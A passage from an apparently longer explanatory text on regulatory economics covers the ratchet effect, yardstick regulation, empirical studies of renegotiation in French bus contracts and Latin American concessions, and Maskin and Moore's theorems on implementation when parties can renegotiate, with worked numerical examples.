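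In the example, a low-cost firm that claims high costs can earn 8 in the first period and 12 in the second. If it tells the truth, it will earn nothing in the second period, so the regulator has to give it the whole 20 in profit in the first, which means paying 36 for 8 units. A high-cost firm can make 8 units for 32, so it can claim to have low costs, keep a profit of 4, and quit before the second period, when the regulator would expect it to produce at a loss. Laffont and Tirole called this strategy "take the money and run."

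To prevent a high-cost firm from claiming low costs, taking the first-period payment and leaving, the regulator can require 9 units instead of 8 from a firm that claims low costs, while still paying it 36. The extra unit costs a high-cost firm twice as much as a low-cost one, and all 9 units cost a high-cost firm 36, so it would make no profit by lying and leaving. The regulator also cuts the high-cost firm's first-period output from 4 units to 3, which reduces what a low-cost firm could earn by claiming high costs.

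The next table compares the three degrees of commitment when the two periods count equally and the regulator gets the firm to reveal its cost immediately.

| | Full commitment | Long-term contract, open to renegotiation | Short-term contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost firm's output in each period | 8, then 8 | 8, then 8 | 9, then 8 |
| High-cost firm's output in each period | 4, then 4 | 4, then 6 | 3, then 6 |
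| Low-cost firm's profit in each period | 8, then 8 | 8, then 12 | 18, then 0 |
| Consumers' expected gain | 40 | 39 | 38.5 |

If the second period counts for at most two thirds as much as the first, the up-front payment is too small for a high-cost firm to profit by taking it and leaving. Consumers then do equally well under short-term contracts and under renegotiation. If the second period counts for a great deal, the regulator again does better to let some firms conceal their costs.

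When firms' costs vary over a continuous range, a regulator using short-term contracts cannot get every firm to reveal its cost. A firm can always pretend to be very slightly less efficient than it is. It loses almost nothing in the first period, because the contract meant for a slightly less efficient firm is nearly as good for it as its own. In the second period, the regulator overestimates the firm's cost and pays it a little more than its true cost.

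The low-cost firm earns more under short-term contracts (18) than under full commitment (16), even though short-term contracts leave the regulator free to exploit it. Armstrong and Sappington explain that the regulator has to compensate the firm in advance for the profit it will lose by revealing its cost. This holds only because the firm in the model has nothing to lose except its private knowledge of its cost. A firm that has already sunk money into pipes or rails is also exposed to hold-up.

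The model also implies that a regulator may be better off knowing less. If the regulator cannot avoid matching prices to costs, a firm that cuts its costs gains only until the regulator notices. Armstrong and Sappington point out that consumers and the firm can both benefit if the regulator takes longer to notice, because the firm then has a reason to cut costs. This is one argument for fixed, fairly long intervals between price reviews.

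### Checking one firm against another

A regulator that supervises several similar firms can also learn about each one by comparing it with the others. If a bus operator claims that its costs are high, the regulator can check whether operators in comparable cities have high costs too. Economists call this yardstick regulation. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* (Faure-Grimaud and Reiche, 2003) lists hospitals, electricity, water and telecommunications among the industries where regulators have used it. The paper shows that yardstick regulation can improve the regulator's information and, under certain conditions, also make the power to commit unnecessary.

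Suppose two firms like the one in the example serve different regions, and their costs match three times out of four. For one period, the regulator could offer to pay each firm 16 for 8 units if it reports low costs. If it reports high costs, the regulator would pay 24 for 6 units, plus a bonus of 6 if the other firm also reports high costs, or minus a fine of 18 if the other firm reports low costs.

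A firm that has high costs gets the bonus three times out of four and pays the fine one time in four, so it breaks even on average. A low-cost firm that lies makes 12 on its output, but the other firm probably has low costs too, so the lying firm pays the fine three times out of four and gets the bonus one time in four. This average loss of 12 cancels the profit from lying. Neither type of firm earns any rent, so the regulator no longer needs to keep a high-cost firm's output below 6. Consumers gain 25 on average from each firm, the same as if the regulator had known all the costs.

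Under short-term contracts, a low-cost firm that lies in the first period can earn another 12 in the second. The regulator still cannot commit to ignoring what it learns, but it can offset this by doubling the first-period bonus to 12 and the fine to 36. An honest high-cost firm still breaks even, and a low-cost firm again gains nothing by lying. A high-cost firm also cannot profit by claiming low costs, collecting a payment and then leaving, because a firm that reports low costs receives no advance payment. After the first period the regulator pays each firm its costs. Consumers expect to gain 50 from each firm over the two periods, more than the 40 that full commitment achieved with a single firm.

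Faure-Grimaud and Reiche prove that this works for any number of periods, however much the parties value the future, and with even the slightest correlation between the firms' costs. If costs can take more than two values, each cost level must also imply a sufficiently different forecast of the other firm's costs.

The weak point is the size of the fines. If the two firms' costs match only 55% of the time, the bonus in the two-period example has to rise to 108 and the fine to 132, although the firm receives only 24 for its output. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche reply that large regulated companies have diversified shareholders who need not fear risk, and that regulators sometimes seek very large penalties. They cite California's attempt to have federal regulators impose $9 billion in penalties on electricity companies, including the bankrupt Enron. This example can also count against their argument,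 since a bankrupt company is unlikely to be able to pay a large fine.

A long-term contract helps if there is a limit to what a firm can lose in one period. In the example with closely matched costs, the regulator could impose a fine of 18 in each of the two periods instead of 36 in the first. This contract is renegotiation-proof, since a firm that is due a second bonus will not give it up, and a regulator that is due a second fine will not waive it. Short-term contracts cannot achieve this, because the regulator would not offer the second bonus when the time came, and a firm facing the second fine would leave. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche find that with a long-term contract the regulator does not need a second firm at the start, as long as a firm with correlated costs might enter later.

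Two other conditions are harder to meet. The firms must not coordinate their reports, because two low-cost firms that both claim high costs would each collect a bonus as well as the profit from lying. The method also works badly if firms have to invest to reduce their costs. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche cite Dalen (1998) and Sobel (1999), who found that a regulator unable to commit before the investment will use the comparison to take all the firms' profit afterwards. Yardstick regulation can therefore overcome the ratchet effect but make hold-up worse, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to get firms to develop new technology.

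### French city buses, 1987 to 2001

French urban transport shows why regulators cannot always rely on comparison. Each city or group of cities contracts with a single operator, and in 2002 three large companies owned most of the operators. These companies mostly avoided bidding against one another, and more than 60% of tenders received only one bid. So in practice, each local authority had to bargain with the company already running its buses.

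*The Cost of Contract Renegotiation* (Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort, 2012) used this industry to estimate how much is lost because authorities cannot commit. It covered 136 contracts observed between 1987 and 2001, from 49 networks in urban areas with more than 100,000 inhabitants, excluding Paris, Lyon and Marseille. A contract typically lasted five or six years. A 1993 law required authorities to put contracts out to tender every five years, but they generally used the tenders to renegotiate with the existing operator, and only two new operators appeared in the whole period.

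The authorities used two kinds of contract. A fixed-price contract gives the operator a set subsidy and lets it keep whatever it saves, while a cost-plus contract reimburses the operator's costs, so the operator has no reason to save. About 55% of the observations were fixed-price. Networks switched contract type 20 times, including 17 switches from cost-plus to fixed-price. Operators that switched to fixed-price then received subsidies about 41% higher than operators that had been on fixed-price contracts all along, after allowing for differences such as network size.

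The theory of renegotiation can explain both facts. An operator that turns down a fixed price reveals that it is not among the most efficient. The authority then has a reason to offer it a more generous fixed price, because the operator will cut its costs once it can keep the savings. Efficient operators can foresee the better offer, so some may be tempted to turn down the first one. The later subsidy corresponds to the increase from 4 units to 6 in the example.

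To measure the effect, Gagnepain and colleagues built a structural model, which means that they estimated the costs and preferences that would lead the parties to sign the contracts they actually signed. In the model, the most efficient operators accept a fixed price in both periods, middling ones begin with cost-plus and switch, and the least efficient stay on cost-plus throughout. The estimation had three steps:

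- The data contain only the subsidy that an operator accepted, so they used the subsidies in other networks to estimate the offers it had turned down.
- They then looked for the spread of underlying costs that best explained the operators' choices. The average was between 14 and 15 million euros, and the second period counted about 1.4 to 3 times as much as the first.
- Finally, they worked out how much weight each authority gave to the operator's profit. For left-wing authorities the estimate was zero, and for right-wing ones it was positive.

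With these estimates, they simulated what would have happened if right-wing authorities had been able to commit fully to operators on fixed-price contracts. In the average network, the payment to the operator would rise by 6.1 million euros. Because taxes distort the economy, raising that money would cost taxpayers 8 million, an increase of 22.4%. The operator's rent would rise by 8.2 million, or 11.5%. Operators therefore lose from renegotiation, and taxpayers gain. Gagnepain and colleagues suggest that this is why operators had been lobbying for longer contracts.

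The total loss is small by comparison. If a euro of profit counts the same as a euro of taxpayers' money, the two figures leave a net gain from commitment of only 0.2 million euros. In a separate simulation on a smaller sample, renegotiation lowered welfare by 0.53 million euros in the average network, and short-term contracts lowered it by 1.26 million. This ranking agrees with the theory, but Gagnepain and colleagues offer the simulated figures only as an illustration. To run the simulation, they had to assume that the first period counted more than the second, which contradicts their estimates.

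In the two-cost example, the low-cost firm gained from renegotiation, whereas the French operators lost. The difference comes from how the authority makes its later offer believable. It keeps the first fixed price low so that many fairly efficient operators turn it down. Raising the later subsidy further would then mean overpaying all of them, so the authority has a reason not to raise it. An authority that could commit would not need to keep the first price low, and the most efficient operators would receive more.

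Gagnepain and colleagues found no sign that subsidies kept rising from one fixed-price contract to the next, as they should have if the rise came from operators gradually gaining bargaining power. Two of their simplifications are more troubling. First, the authority in the model ignores an operator's bills under a cost-plus contract, although it could learn the operator's underlying efficiency from them, since the operator has no reason to cut its costs. Second, the model assumes that an operator's underlying cost never changes, which rules out any benefit from renegotiating a contract to suit new conditions. A full account would have to set that benefit against the estimated loss. The model also leaves out any effect on investment, however, which could make the true loss from renegotiation higher.

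### Latin American concessions, 1989 to 2000

In all these models the parties foresee the renegotiation and write its result into the first contract, so an observer would never see them reopen it. Real contracts do get reopened. During the 1990s, Latin American governments handed many roads, railways, ports and water systems to private companies under concessions, which are contracts to run a service for a limited time. These contracts were meant to last 15 to 30 years, but outside telecommunications the parties renegotiated more than 40% of them, and in 60% of those cases they did so within three years.

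*Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2002) attributes this to weak enforcement. In its model, a firm accepts a concession before it knows its costs. If those costs turn out to be high, the firm would lose money under the contract, so it tries to renegotiate. The government may fail to hold the firm to the contract, but it is more likely to succeed if it spends more on courts and regulators. Because enforcement costs money, the government accepts some risk of renegotiation. The model also implies that making bargaining cheaper, for example through a formal arbitration process, leads to more renegotiation because the government has less reason to pay for enforcement.

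Guasch and colleagues tested the model on 307 transport and water concessions in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico from a World Bank database. They counted only substantial revisions as renegotiations, not adjustments that the contract provided for. By 2000, the parties had renegotiated 162 of the concessions, or 53%. The final share was probably higher, since most of the contracts still had many years to run. The tests concentrated on the 53 renegotiations that firms had initiated, 49 of them in transport. In Brazil and Mexico, the government had almost always started the process, alone or with the firm.

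They then estimated how the chance that a firm would reopen its contract in a given year depended on the contract, the country and the state of the economy. The table gives the main results.

| Condition | Effect on renegotiation by firms |
|---|---|
| A regulator already existed when the government awarded the concession | Less likely |
| Better public administration | Less likely |
| More corruption | More likely |
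| Price cap | More likely |
| Contract requires the firm to invest | More likely |
| Only private money finances the project | More likely |
| Recession | More likely |
| Year after a national election | More likely, but the evidence is weak |

Some of these results are hard to interpret because governments do not choose contract terms at random. They may, for instance, guarantee a firm's income only when a project is already risky. Guasch and colleagues tried to correct for this by first predicting each term from the sector and the quality of the country's institutions. After the correction, price caps and private finance were still associated with more renegotiation, and longer contracts and competitive bidding with less. Arbitration had no clear effect. But the correction is only partial because, as Guasch and colleagues admit, the quality of institutions probably also affects renegotiation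 directly. The benefit of having a regulator became statistically insignificant in three of the five corrected estimates. Guasch and colleagues suggest that a regulator may help mainly by choosing suitable terms.

Governments also reopened concessions to their own advantage. Guasch and colleagues describe mayors who cut water prices during re-election campaigns, and new governments that refused to honour price increases agreed by their predecessors. Investors demand a higher return to cover the risk of such unilateral changes. Guasch and Spiller (1999) had earlier estimated this premium at 2 to 6 percentage points. If it is 5 points, the government receives about 35% less for the concession, or customers pay about 20% more.

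The result for price caps is a problem for regulators who want firms to reduce their costs. A price cap limits what the firm can charge, whatever it spends, so the firm keeps its savings but also bears any unexpected increase in costs. Firms under a price cap therefore had the most to gain from renegotiating in a recession or after a devaluation. About three quarters of Latin American concessions used price caps. Some governments tried to limit the firm's risk by guaranteeing it a minimum income, but after the correction for contract choice, concessions with this guarantee were more likely to be renegotiated.

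## What can be implemented when outcomes can be renegotiated, 1987 to 1999

Firms in Latin America often reopened their concessions because governments could not hold them to the terms. Renegotiation can also spoil an agreement that courts enforce perfectly, even when the regulator knows as much as the firm. Maskin and Moore studied this case in a paper drafted in 1987 and published in 1999. They assume that the parties can observe the state but courts cannot verify it, and that the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate. In five theorems, they identify the choice rules that the parties can still implement.

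### How bargaining changes each outcome

Earlier work on implementation mostly treated a mechanism's outcome as final. Many of its mechanisms deter cheating by threatening a wasteful outcome, such as the destruction of valuable goods. Parties who play as intended never reach that outcome, so including the threat does not make them worse off. But if one party cheats, both would rather renegotiate than accept the waste, and a party that expects to renegotiate is less deterred from cheating.

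Maskin and Moore treat the bargaining itself as a black box. Their renegotiation function h(*a*, θ) leaves out offers and counteroffers and records only where the talks end. They give reasons for each of their three assumptions about it:

- **Predictable.** The parties need to foresee the result only once they know the state. They may be unsure when they sign, because the state can include their bargaining strength. Two states may even differ in nothing else.
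- **Efficient.** If the talks were heading for something wasteful, one party could propose an improvement that the other would accept.
- **Individually rational.** A party that would lose from new terms can insist on the existing ones.

The first two assumptions are strong, but they make the parties' task harder. If talks sometimes broke down or ended unpredictably, cheating would be riskier and the agreement easier to protect. An agreement that works under these assumptions should therefore not fail merely because real bargaining is messier.

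### What every two-party agreement must satisfy

Suppose that some agreement between a firm and a regulator does implement a choice rule. In each state, each party then has an equilibrium way of playing, which is its best response to what the other does. Write *a*(θ, φ) for the default outcome if the firm plays as it would in state θ while the regulator plays as it would in state φ. This outcome may be a lottery. Theorem 1 states that, for every pair of states θ and φ:

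- h(*a*(θ, θ), θ) is an intended outcome in state θ;
- in state θ, the firm likes h(*a*(θ, θ), θ) at least as much as h(*a*(φ, θ), θ);
- in state θ, the regulator likes h(*a*(θ, θ), θ) at least as much as h(*a*(θ, φ), θ).

The second and third lines must hold because, if either failed, one of the parties would gain by playing as though the state were φ, and the supposed equilibrium would not be an equilibrium. The same argument applies however many rounds the mechanism has.

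These conditions are enough to show that the licence example has no solution if the regulator makes the final offer. In that case, the parties renegotiate a refusal (*b*) in the manageable state into a licence (*c*) on harsher terms than the agreed ones (*a*). If the firm plays as if the technology were manageable and the regulator plays as if it were not, the same default outcome has to deter both the regulator from bluffing in the manageable state and the firm from bluffing in the unmanageable one.

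In the manageable state, the regulator gets 5 by playing honestly. If the default were *b* or *c*, it would end up with *c* and get 8. Even a small chance of either would give it more than 5, so the default has to be *a* for certain. But then, in the unmanageable state, the firm can get *a*, worth 10 to it, by playing as if the technology were manageable, while honest play leads to a refusal, worth 0. The firm therefore plays dishonestly, and no mechanism can implement the rule.

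If the firm makes the final offer, a refusal in the manageable state leads back to *a*. The parties can then use *b* as the default, which gives a bluffing regulator 5 and a bluffing firm 0, the same as each would get by being honest.

### Weaker threats and lost differences

Bargaining can interfere with a mechanism in two ways. The simpler is by softening punishments, as when the regulator replaces a needless refusal with harsher terms.

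Bargaining can also hide the difference between two states. A mechanism can produce different results in two states only if at least one party ranks the outcomes differently in them, which Maskin and Moore call preference reversal. Otherwise the parties would play the mechanism the same way in both. Without renegotiation, the regulator's choice between granting and refusing the licence reveals the state. When renegotiation turns a refusal in the manageable state into *c*, the regulator refuses in both states, so its choice no longer reveals which one holds.

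Both problems occur at once in the licence example, so it cannot show which matters more. Maskin and Moore separate them with an investment example and conclude that weak punishment is usually the more serious problem.

### A firm that does not invest

Suppose a firm supplies a public service that is worth 10 to the regulator and nothing to the firm. Before delivery, the firm can spend 7 on an improvement that raises the value to 20. This creates a net gain of 3, so the firm ought to make the improvement. Both parties can see whether it has done so, but a court cannot. If they have to bargain over delivery, they split the gain from delivery equally. For now, neither party minds risk.

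Without a contract, the regulator pays 10 for the improved service and 5 for the basic one. Investing would cost the firm 7 and earn it only an extra 5, so it does not invest.

Setting a price of 19 in advance and letting the regulator refuse delivery would induce the firm to invest only if the parties could not renegotiate. The regulator would then accept a service worth 20 and refuse one worth 10, so the firm would earn 12 after its costs by investing and nothing otherwise. If the parties can renegotiate, the regulator will refuse the improved service too, because it can then bargain the price down from 19 to 10, which leaves the firm no better off than without a contract. Removing the right to refuse would not help, because the firm would then receive 19 whether or not it had invested.

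Theorem 1 shows that more ingenious contracts fail too. Let *P* be the average amount the regulator ends up paying if the firm has invested, and *p* the average amount if it has not. The critical default is the one that results when the firm plays as if it had invested and the regulator plays as if the firm had not. In general, this default is a lottery. With probability λ, the firm delivers at price *r*. Otherwise it does not deliver, though the regulator may still owe it a payment *s*. The parties then bargain, and the regulator pays a further 10 for an improved service or 5 for a basic one.

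If the firm has invested, the regulator must not gain by playing as if it had not:

*P* ≤ λ*r* + (1 − λ)(*s* + 10)

If the firm has not invested, it must not gain by playing as if it had:

*p* ≥ λ*r* + (1 − λ)(*s* + 5)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *P* − *p* ≤ 5(1 − λ). The prices *r* and *s* cancel, and the reward for investing is at most 5. The investment costs 7, so no contract between these two parties can induce the firm to make it. As Maskin and Moore put it, a contract can return to the firm at most fifty cents of each dollar of benefit the firm gives the other side.

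The limit depends on how the parties split the gains when they bargain. If the firm received 80% of them instead of half, the reward could be 8 by the same calculation, and the firm would invest even without a contract. This is why giving one side all the bargaining power, as Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey proposed, is so effective if the parties cannot undo it.

Under Theorem 2, Theorem 1's necessary conditions are also sufficient if the Pareto frontier is linear in every state. A linear frontier means that any lottery between two Pareto-optimal outcomes is also Pareto-optimal. This holds when both parties are indifferent to risk and can pay each other money. The mechanism can then be simple. Each party names a state, and the contract lists a default outcome for each pair of answers. After bargaining, whatever one party gains the other loses, so every equilibrium gives the parties the same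 payoffs and the designer does not have to rule out unwanted ones.

In the service example, the parties can therefore implement any two prices as long as the improved service costs between 0 and 5 more than the basic one. For instance, they could agree on 14 for the improved service and 9 for the basic one, instead of the 10 and 5 they would reach without a contract. This lets them decide who gets the surplus but does not give the firm a larger reward for investing.

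The limit also holds when there are more than two possible values. Maskin and Sjöström (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, report a result by Segal and Whinston for states that vary continuously. In this example, it implies that the firm's revenue can rise by at most half of any increase in value, however small.

### Punishing both sides at once

Investment fails in this example even though the regulator's preferences still depend on the state, so an outsider could infer the state from its choices. Suppose the regulator can either buy the service for 7.5 or reject that offer and bargain again. If the service is worth 20, buying gives the regulator 12.5 and bargaining gives it 10, so it buys. If the service is worth 10, buying gives it 2.5 and bargaining gives it 5, so it rejects the offer.

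Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, had shown how much such a test can achieve when the parties cannot renegotiate. In their simplest design, one party announces the state and the other agrees or challenges. After a challenge, the first party must choose between two outcomes that it ranks differently in the two states. The outcomes are chosen so that the second party gains from challenging a false announcement and loses from challenging a true one. Moore and Repullo use subgame-perfect equilibrium, which rules out empty threats by requiring each party's plan to be its best option at every stage, including stages it never expects to reach. If the parties can trade money or some other divisible good, mechanisms with at most three stages can implement almost any choice rule.

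With only two parties, however, this result relies on being able to waste some of the good, and parties who can renegotiate will agree not to waste it. If the firm and the regulator contradict each other, a court cannot tell which one is lying, so the safest deterrent is to punish both. When the frontier is linear, efficient bargaining prevents joint punishment, because anything one party loses goes to the other.

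Maskin and Moore's first way around renegotiation relies on the parties' dislike of risk. A coin toss that moves money from one party to the other may leave nothing to renegotiate once it is settled. But if both parties are risk-averse, facing the toss makes them both worse off.

Suppose the contract sets a price of 20 for the improved service and 10 for the basic one, and the firm announces which it is supplying. If the firm says basic, the regulator pays 10. If it says improved, the regulator can either agree and pay 20 or challenge the announcement. A challenge cancels delivery, and a machine immediately tosses a coin. On heads, the regulator pays the firm 20. On tails, the firm pays the regulator 12. The parties then bargain over delivery as before.

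On average, the toss transfers 4 from the regulator to the firm. Suppose each party, however rich or poor, would give up 8 to have this average transfer for certain instead of the toss. The toss is then as bad for the regulator as paying 12 for certain, and as bad for the firm as losing 4 for certain.

If the firm has invested and says so, the regulator gets 20 − 20 = 0 by agreeing. Challenging would gain it 10 in the later bargaining but impose the equivalent of a loss of 12, leaving it with 10 − 12 = −2, so it agrees. If the firm has not invested but claims that it has, the regulator gets 10 − 20 = −10 by agreeing and 5 − 12 = −7 by challenging, so it challenges. The firm is then left with 5 − 4 = 1 instead of the 10 it would have received for telling the truth. The firm therefore tells the truth whether or not it has invested. It earns 20 − 7 = 13 if it invests and 10 if it does not, so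 it invests.

These prices give the regulator nothing, but the firm can pay the regulator when they sign the contract. If it paid 6, the firm would end up with 7 and the regulator with 6, compared with 5 each without a contract.

The machine has to be fast, because if the parties had time to talk between the challenge and the toss, they would cancel the toss. They can still talk before the challenge, however. A firm that has lied about its investment knows that a challenge is coming, and both sides would prefer to settle. The challenge would leave the firm with 1 and the other side with −7, a total of −6, while the service is worth 10, so a settlement makes them better off by 16 in total. If they split this gain equally, the firm ends up with 9, which is less than the 10 it would have had by being honest, so the prospect of settling does not tempt it to lie. *Unforeseen Contingencies and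 Incomplete Contracts* applies the same reasoning to false challenges, which a severe enough lottery still deters even if the parties settle before it takes place.

Theorem 3 generalizes the idea by giving conditions under which two parties can implement a choice rule in subgame-perfect equilibrium even if the frontier is not linear. All comparisons are between the results of bargaining, not the defaults.

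1. For each state, there is a default that leads to an intended outcome in that state.
2. If the default for state θ would lead to the wrong outcome in state φ, one of the parties undergoes a preference reversal. There are two outcomes, *b* and *c*, such that this party likes *b* at least as much as *c* in θ but strictly prefers *c* in φ.
3. None of the outcomes in the first two conditions is ever either party's favourite.
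4. Some outcome is worse for both parties, in every state, than all of those outcomes.

The service example meets these conditions. Delivery at 20 or at 10 is efficient in both states, the choice between buying at 7.5 and bargaining again provides the reversal, and there is always a price each party would prefer. The fourth condition requires risk aversion, because only a gamble can be bad enough for both parties. The first three hold even if the parties are indifferent to risk, which is why Maskin and Moore attribute the failure of investment to weak punishment. Under Theorem 2, the ability to punish both parties also guarantees that the necessary reversal exists.

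The general mechanism behind Theorem 3 is far more complicated than the coin toss. The parties announce states and whole numbers, and in some circumstances whoever names the largest number chooses the outcome. Each party would always want to name a larger number than the other, so no equilibrium can end in such a contest. This removes equilibria that the designer does not want. No regulator would adopt such a procedure, but Maskin and Sjöström defend this kind of construction because it has to cover a huge range of problems and is meant to show which choice rules can be implemented. Simple mechanisms often exist for particular cases, as the coin toss shows.

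### Paying someone else

The second escape works even if neither party is averse to risk. They bring in a third party, whom they pay if they disagree, so both can lose money at once. The third party doesn't need to know anything about the service.

The contract is the same as before, except that after a challenge the firm does not deliver and the regulator pays 12.5 to the third party. The firm neither pays nor receives anything at that point. The firm and the regulator then bargain over delivery and split the gain equally. The table shows what happens after the firm claims to have invested. The firm's payoffs exclude the cost of investing, which it has already paid or avoided.

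| | Service worth 20 | Service worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator agrees: regulator's payoff | 20 − 20 = 0 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Regulator challenges: regulator's payoff | 10 − 12.5 = −2.5 | 5 − 12.5 = −7.5 |
| Regulator's choice | Agree | Challenge |
| Firm's payoff from this claim | 20 | 5 |
| Firm's payoff if it says the service is basic | 10 | 10 |

The firm tells the truth in both states. It earns 13 by investing and 10 by not investing, so it invests. If everyone plays as intended, nobody pays the third party. The fine is 12.5 here, but any amount above 10 and below 15 would work. With a lower fine, the regulator would challenge an honest firm, and with a higher one, it would let a false claim pass.

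A fine paid to a third party would not deter a public regulator if the third party were the treasury and the regulator regarded the payment as no loss to the public.

A third participant also helps in more general settings. When two parties give conflicting accounts, it is hard to tell who deviated, but with three or more, a lone deviator can be identified because the others agree. Theorem 4 therefore drops the requirement of an outcome that is bad for everyone. With at least three parties, the first two conditions of Theorem 3 are necessary for implementation in subgame-perfect equilibrium. They are also sufficient if none of the intended outcomes is any party's favourite and no outcome is the favourite of two parties at once. These extra requirements are mild, since a party that values money would usually prefer an outcome that gives it more and the others less.

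Theorem 5 also concerns three or more parties, but it covers Nash equilibrium, in which each party only has to respond best to what the others actually do. Without renegotiation, the main requirement for Nash implementation is monotonicity, which means that when preferences change, an intended outcome must remain intended unless it falls relative to some alternative in someone's ranking. Moore and Repullo explain why this can be awkward. Suppose that households share the cost of a bridge that each values at 1, and that one household then comes to value it at 100. A monotonic rule must keep the old charges, because the bridge at those charges has not fallen in anyone's ranking, even though it might seem fair to charge that household more.

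Maskin and Moore adapt the condition by comparing the results of bargaining. Renegotiation-monotonicity requires that, for each state θ, some default *a* leads to an intended outcome. The same default must also lead to an intended outcome in any other state φ, unless some party prefers the result of a different default in φ but did not in θ. The condition is necessary, and it is sufficient if no outcome is the favourite of two parties (Theorem 5).

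The prices of 20 and 10 pass the test. If the service is worth 20, the regulator would rather pay 20 than refuse and be fined 12.5, but if it is worth 10, the regulator prefers the fine. In the other direction, suppose the firm can either sell at 10 or receive 4 and then bargain over delivery. If the service is basic, the firm prefers to sell at 10, because the alternative gives it only 9. If the service is improved, the firm prefers the alternative, which gives it 14.

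### Settlements and bribes

Payments to the third party are easier to avoid than the theorems suggest. As Maskin and Tirole point out, two parties about to pay an outsider would rather write a new contract and share the money. Suppose the firm has not invested but claims that it has. A challenge would leave the regulator with −7.5 and the firm with 5. They can avoid this if the regulator agrees to pay 20 and the firm quietly gives part of it back. Together they save 12.5, and splitting that equally leaves the firm with 11.25, more than the 10 it would get for telling the truth.

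So the firm lies, and the contract no longer delivers the intended prices. The firm still invests, because investing brings 13, but it would not if the investment cost 9. The parties can restore the incentive to tell the truth by fining the firm as well. If a challenge also costs the firm 5, a false claim followed by a settlement brings it only 8.75.

Collusion between the third party and one of the original two is harder to prevent. Suppose the firm has invested and says so. The regulator challenges anyway and pays the third party 12.5, and the third party secretly returns 11. The regulator ends up with 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 instead of 0, and the third party keeps 1.5. The firm earns 10 on an investment of 7, so it would have done better to collect 10 for the basic service without investing. Oliver Hart and John Moore had raised this objection in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* in 1988,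 and many economists took it to mean that the solution requires a completely honest third party. Maskin and Moore mention the problem in a footnote and leave it open.

In *Contracting with Third Parties* (2009), Baliga and Sjöström respond that the colluders also need a contract, which should face the same difficulties as the original. The third party promises to return any fine it receives. But if the original proceedings are private, the judge who enforces the secret deal cannot tell whether a fine was paid, so the third party can keep the money and deny receiving it. A regulator that foresees this will not accept the deal. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a well-designed contract with a corruptible third party can still induce efficient investment.

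This depends on outsiders learning nothing from what the original judge orders. The contract therefore prescribes the same trade whatever the parties say. The mechanism in the table would need changing, because anyone can see that a challenge has stopped delivery. The condition would also be hard to meet in regulation, where hearings and payments are often public. This openness would help the colluders enforce their deal, although openness normally guards against corruption. The regulator and the third party may not need a court to enforce the deal if they expect to work together for years and each values the other's goodwill.

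Maskin and Sjöström describe another result, which Sjöström proved in 1999. With three or more participants, a mechanism can implement any Pareto-optimal rule that depends only on how the participants rank outcomes, subject to some technical conditions. The designer does not need to know exactly how the participants would renegotiate. The mechanism also resists collusion, but only if the colluders cannot sign binding agreements with each other beforehand.

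### Where the authors disagree

Maskin and Moore disagreed about how seriously to take these results. Maskin believed, but Moore did not, that fully rational parties should be able to bind themselves not to renegotiate, and so could avoid the problem the theorems describe. They also disagreed about whether lotteries could be used in practice.

Maskin and Tirole argue that parties could bind themselves not to renegotiate. The usual objection is that a court becomes involved only if one party sues, so nobody can stop them from agreeing to abandon a contract. Maskin and Tirole reply that the parties could register the contract publicly and carry it out in front of an arbitrator, as already happens in some labour negotiations. To discourage a second contract, the first could entitle either party to collect a large penalty from the other by producing a copy of the second. In the service example,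 a regulator that had refused delivery could still propose a new price of 10, but neither side would dare to sign the new contract if the other could collect 50 by revealing it.

Hart pointed out to Maskin and Tirole that the parties could get around this clause by trading through a middleman, since each contract with the middleman would be a first contract. Maskin and Tirole answer that the original contract could also ban dealings with outsiders. A permanent ban would block legitimate business, so they would impose it only after a party had deviated. They concede that renegotiation is widespread in practice, but say that economists have no theory of why rational people allow it.

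Hart also asked whether a party could insure itself against the lottery. A risk-neutral insurer could take over the regulator's side of the coin toss for its average cost of 4. Challenging an honest firm would then give the regulator 10 − 4 = 6 instead of −2, and the firm would no longer invest. Maskin and Tirole suggest keeping the details of the randomizing device secret so that no insurer could cover the gamble. A public body may find this difficult if it has to account for its spending.

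The parties to a regulatory agreement may also not be risk-averse enough. A government can spread a loss over millions of taxpayers. Maskin and Tirole need only one risk-averse party, but a large firm with diversified shareholders may not be risk-averse either, as Faure-Grimaud and Reiche's defence of large fines implies. The less the parties mind risk, the larger the sums at stake in the toss must be. Maskin and Tirole conjecture that a more elaborate mechanism could work with small penalties, but they do not prove it.

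Hart and Moore (1998) replied in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, where they assess Maskin and Tirole's criticisms and construct a model to provide a rigorous basis for the idea that contracts are incomplete.

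## Actions that nobody could list when signing, 1995 to 2023

Maskin and Moore's theorems apply to parties who know every possible outcome when they sign and learn only later how much each one is worth. New technology can break this assumption in two ways. An agreement may require something that turns out to be impossible, or it may omit the best option because nobody had thought of it.

### Orders that nobody can carry out

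Most work on implementation assumes that the designer of a mechanism knows what is feasible but not what people want. Hurwicz, Maskin and Postlewaite (1995), in *Feasible Nash Implementation of Social Choice*, studied a designer who does not know what the participants own, and so cannot tell which trades are possible. Their mechanism must never prescribe an impossible trade, even after somebody lies, because people decide whether to lie by comparing the consequences, and an order that nobody can carry out has no definite consequence. Critics had made a similar complaint about older market models, which did not guarantee feasible trades until prices settled.

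Suppose a regulator wants a factory to remove half the pollution it is able to remove. The factory says it can remove 4 tonnes, but a rival says the factory can remove 10. If the regulator believes the rival, it orders the factory to remove 5 tonnes. If the factory was telling the truth, it cannot comply, and the rival may have exaggerated to cause this.

Hurwicz and colleagues prevent infeasible orders by not letting participants claim more than they have. The designer can enforce this by making them "place the claimed endowments on the table," a phrase that Yoshihara and Yamada (2018), in *Nash Implementation in Production Economies with Unequal Skills*, quote from the earlier work. Each participant then has at least what they claim, so any order within the claims is feasible. But a factory that could remove 10 tonnes can still demonstrate only 4, so the rule has to make it worthwhile to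 show everything.

The reward needed to get a factory to reveal a process depends on whether the factory can still use the process while hiding it. Hurwicz and colleagues distinguish participants who can withhold goods from those who can only destroy them. A factory that earns 6 by running a process in secret will not reveal it for less than 6, but a factory that can hide the process only by scrapping it will settle for much less.

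Hurwicz and colleagues also bar anyone who owns something from claiming to own nothing. Without this rule, everyone might claim to own nothing. The only feasible order would then be for nobody to do anything, and no participant could improve matters by being the only one to tell the truth. Car makers in the 1970s were in a similar position under the fixed limit, because a firm wanted to invest only if another did.

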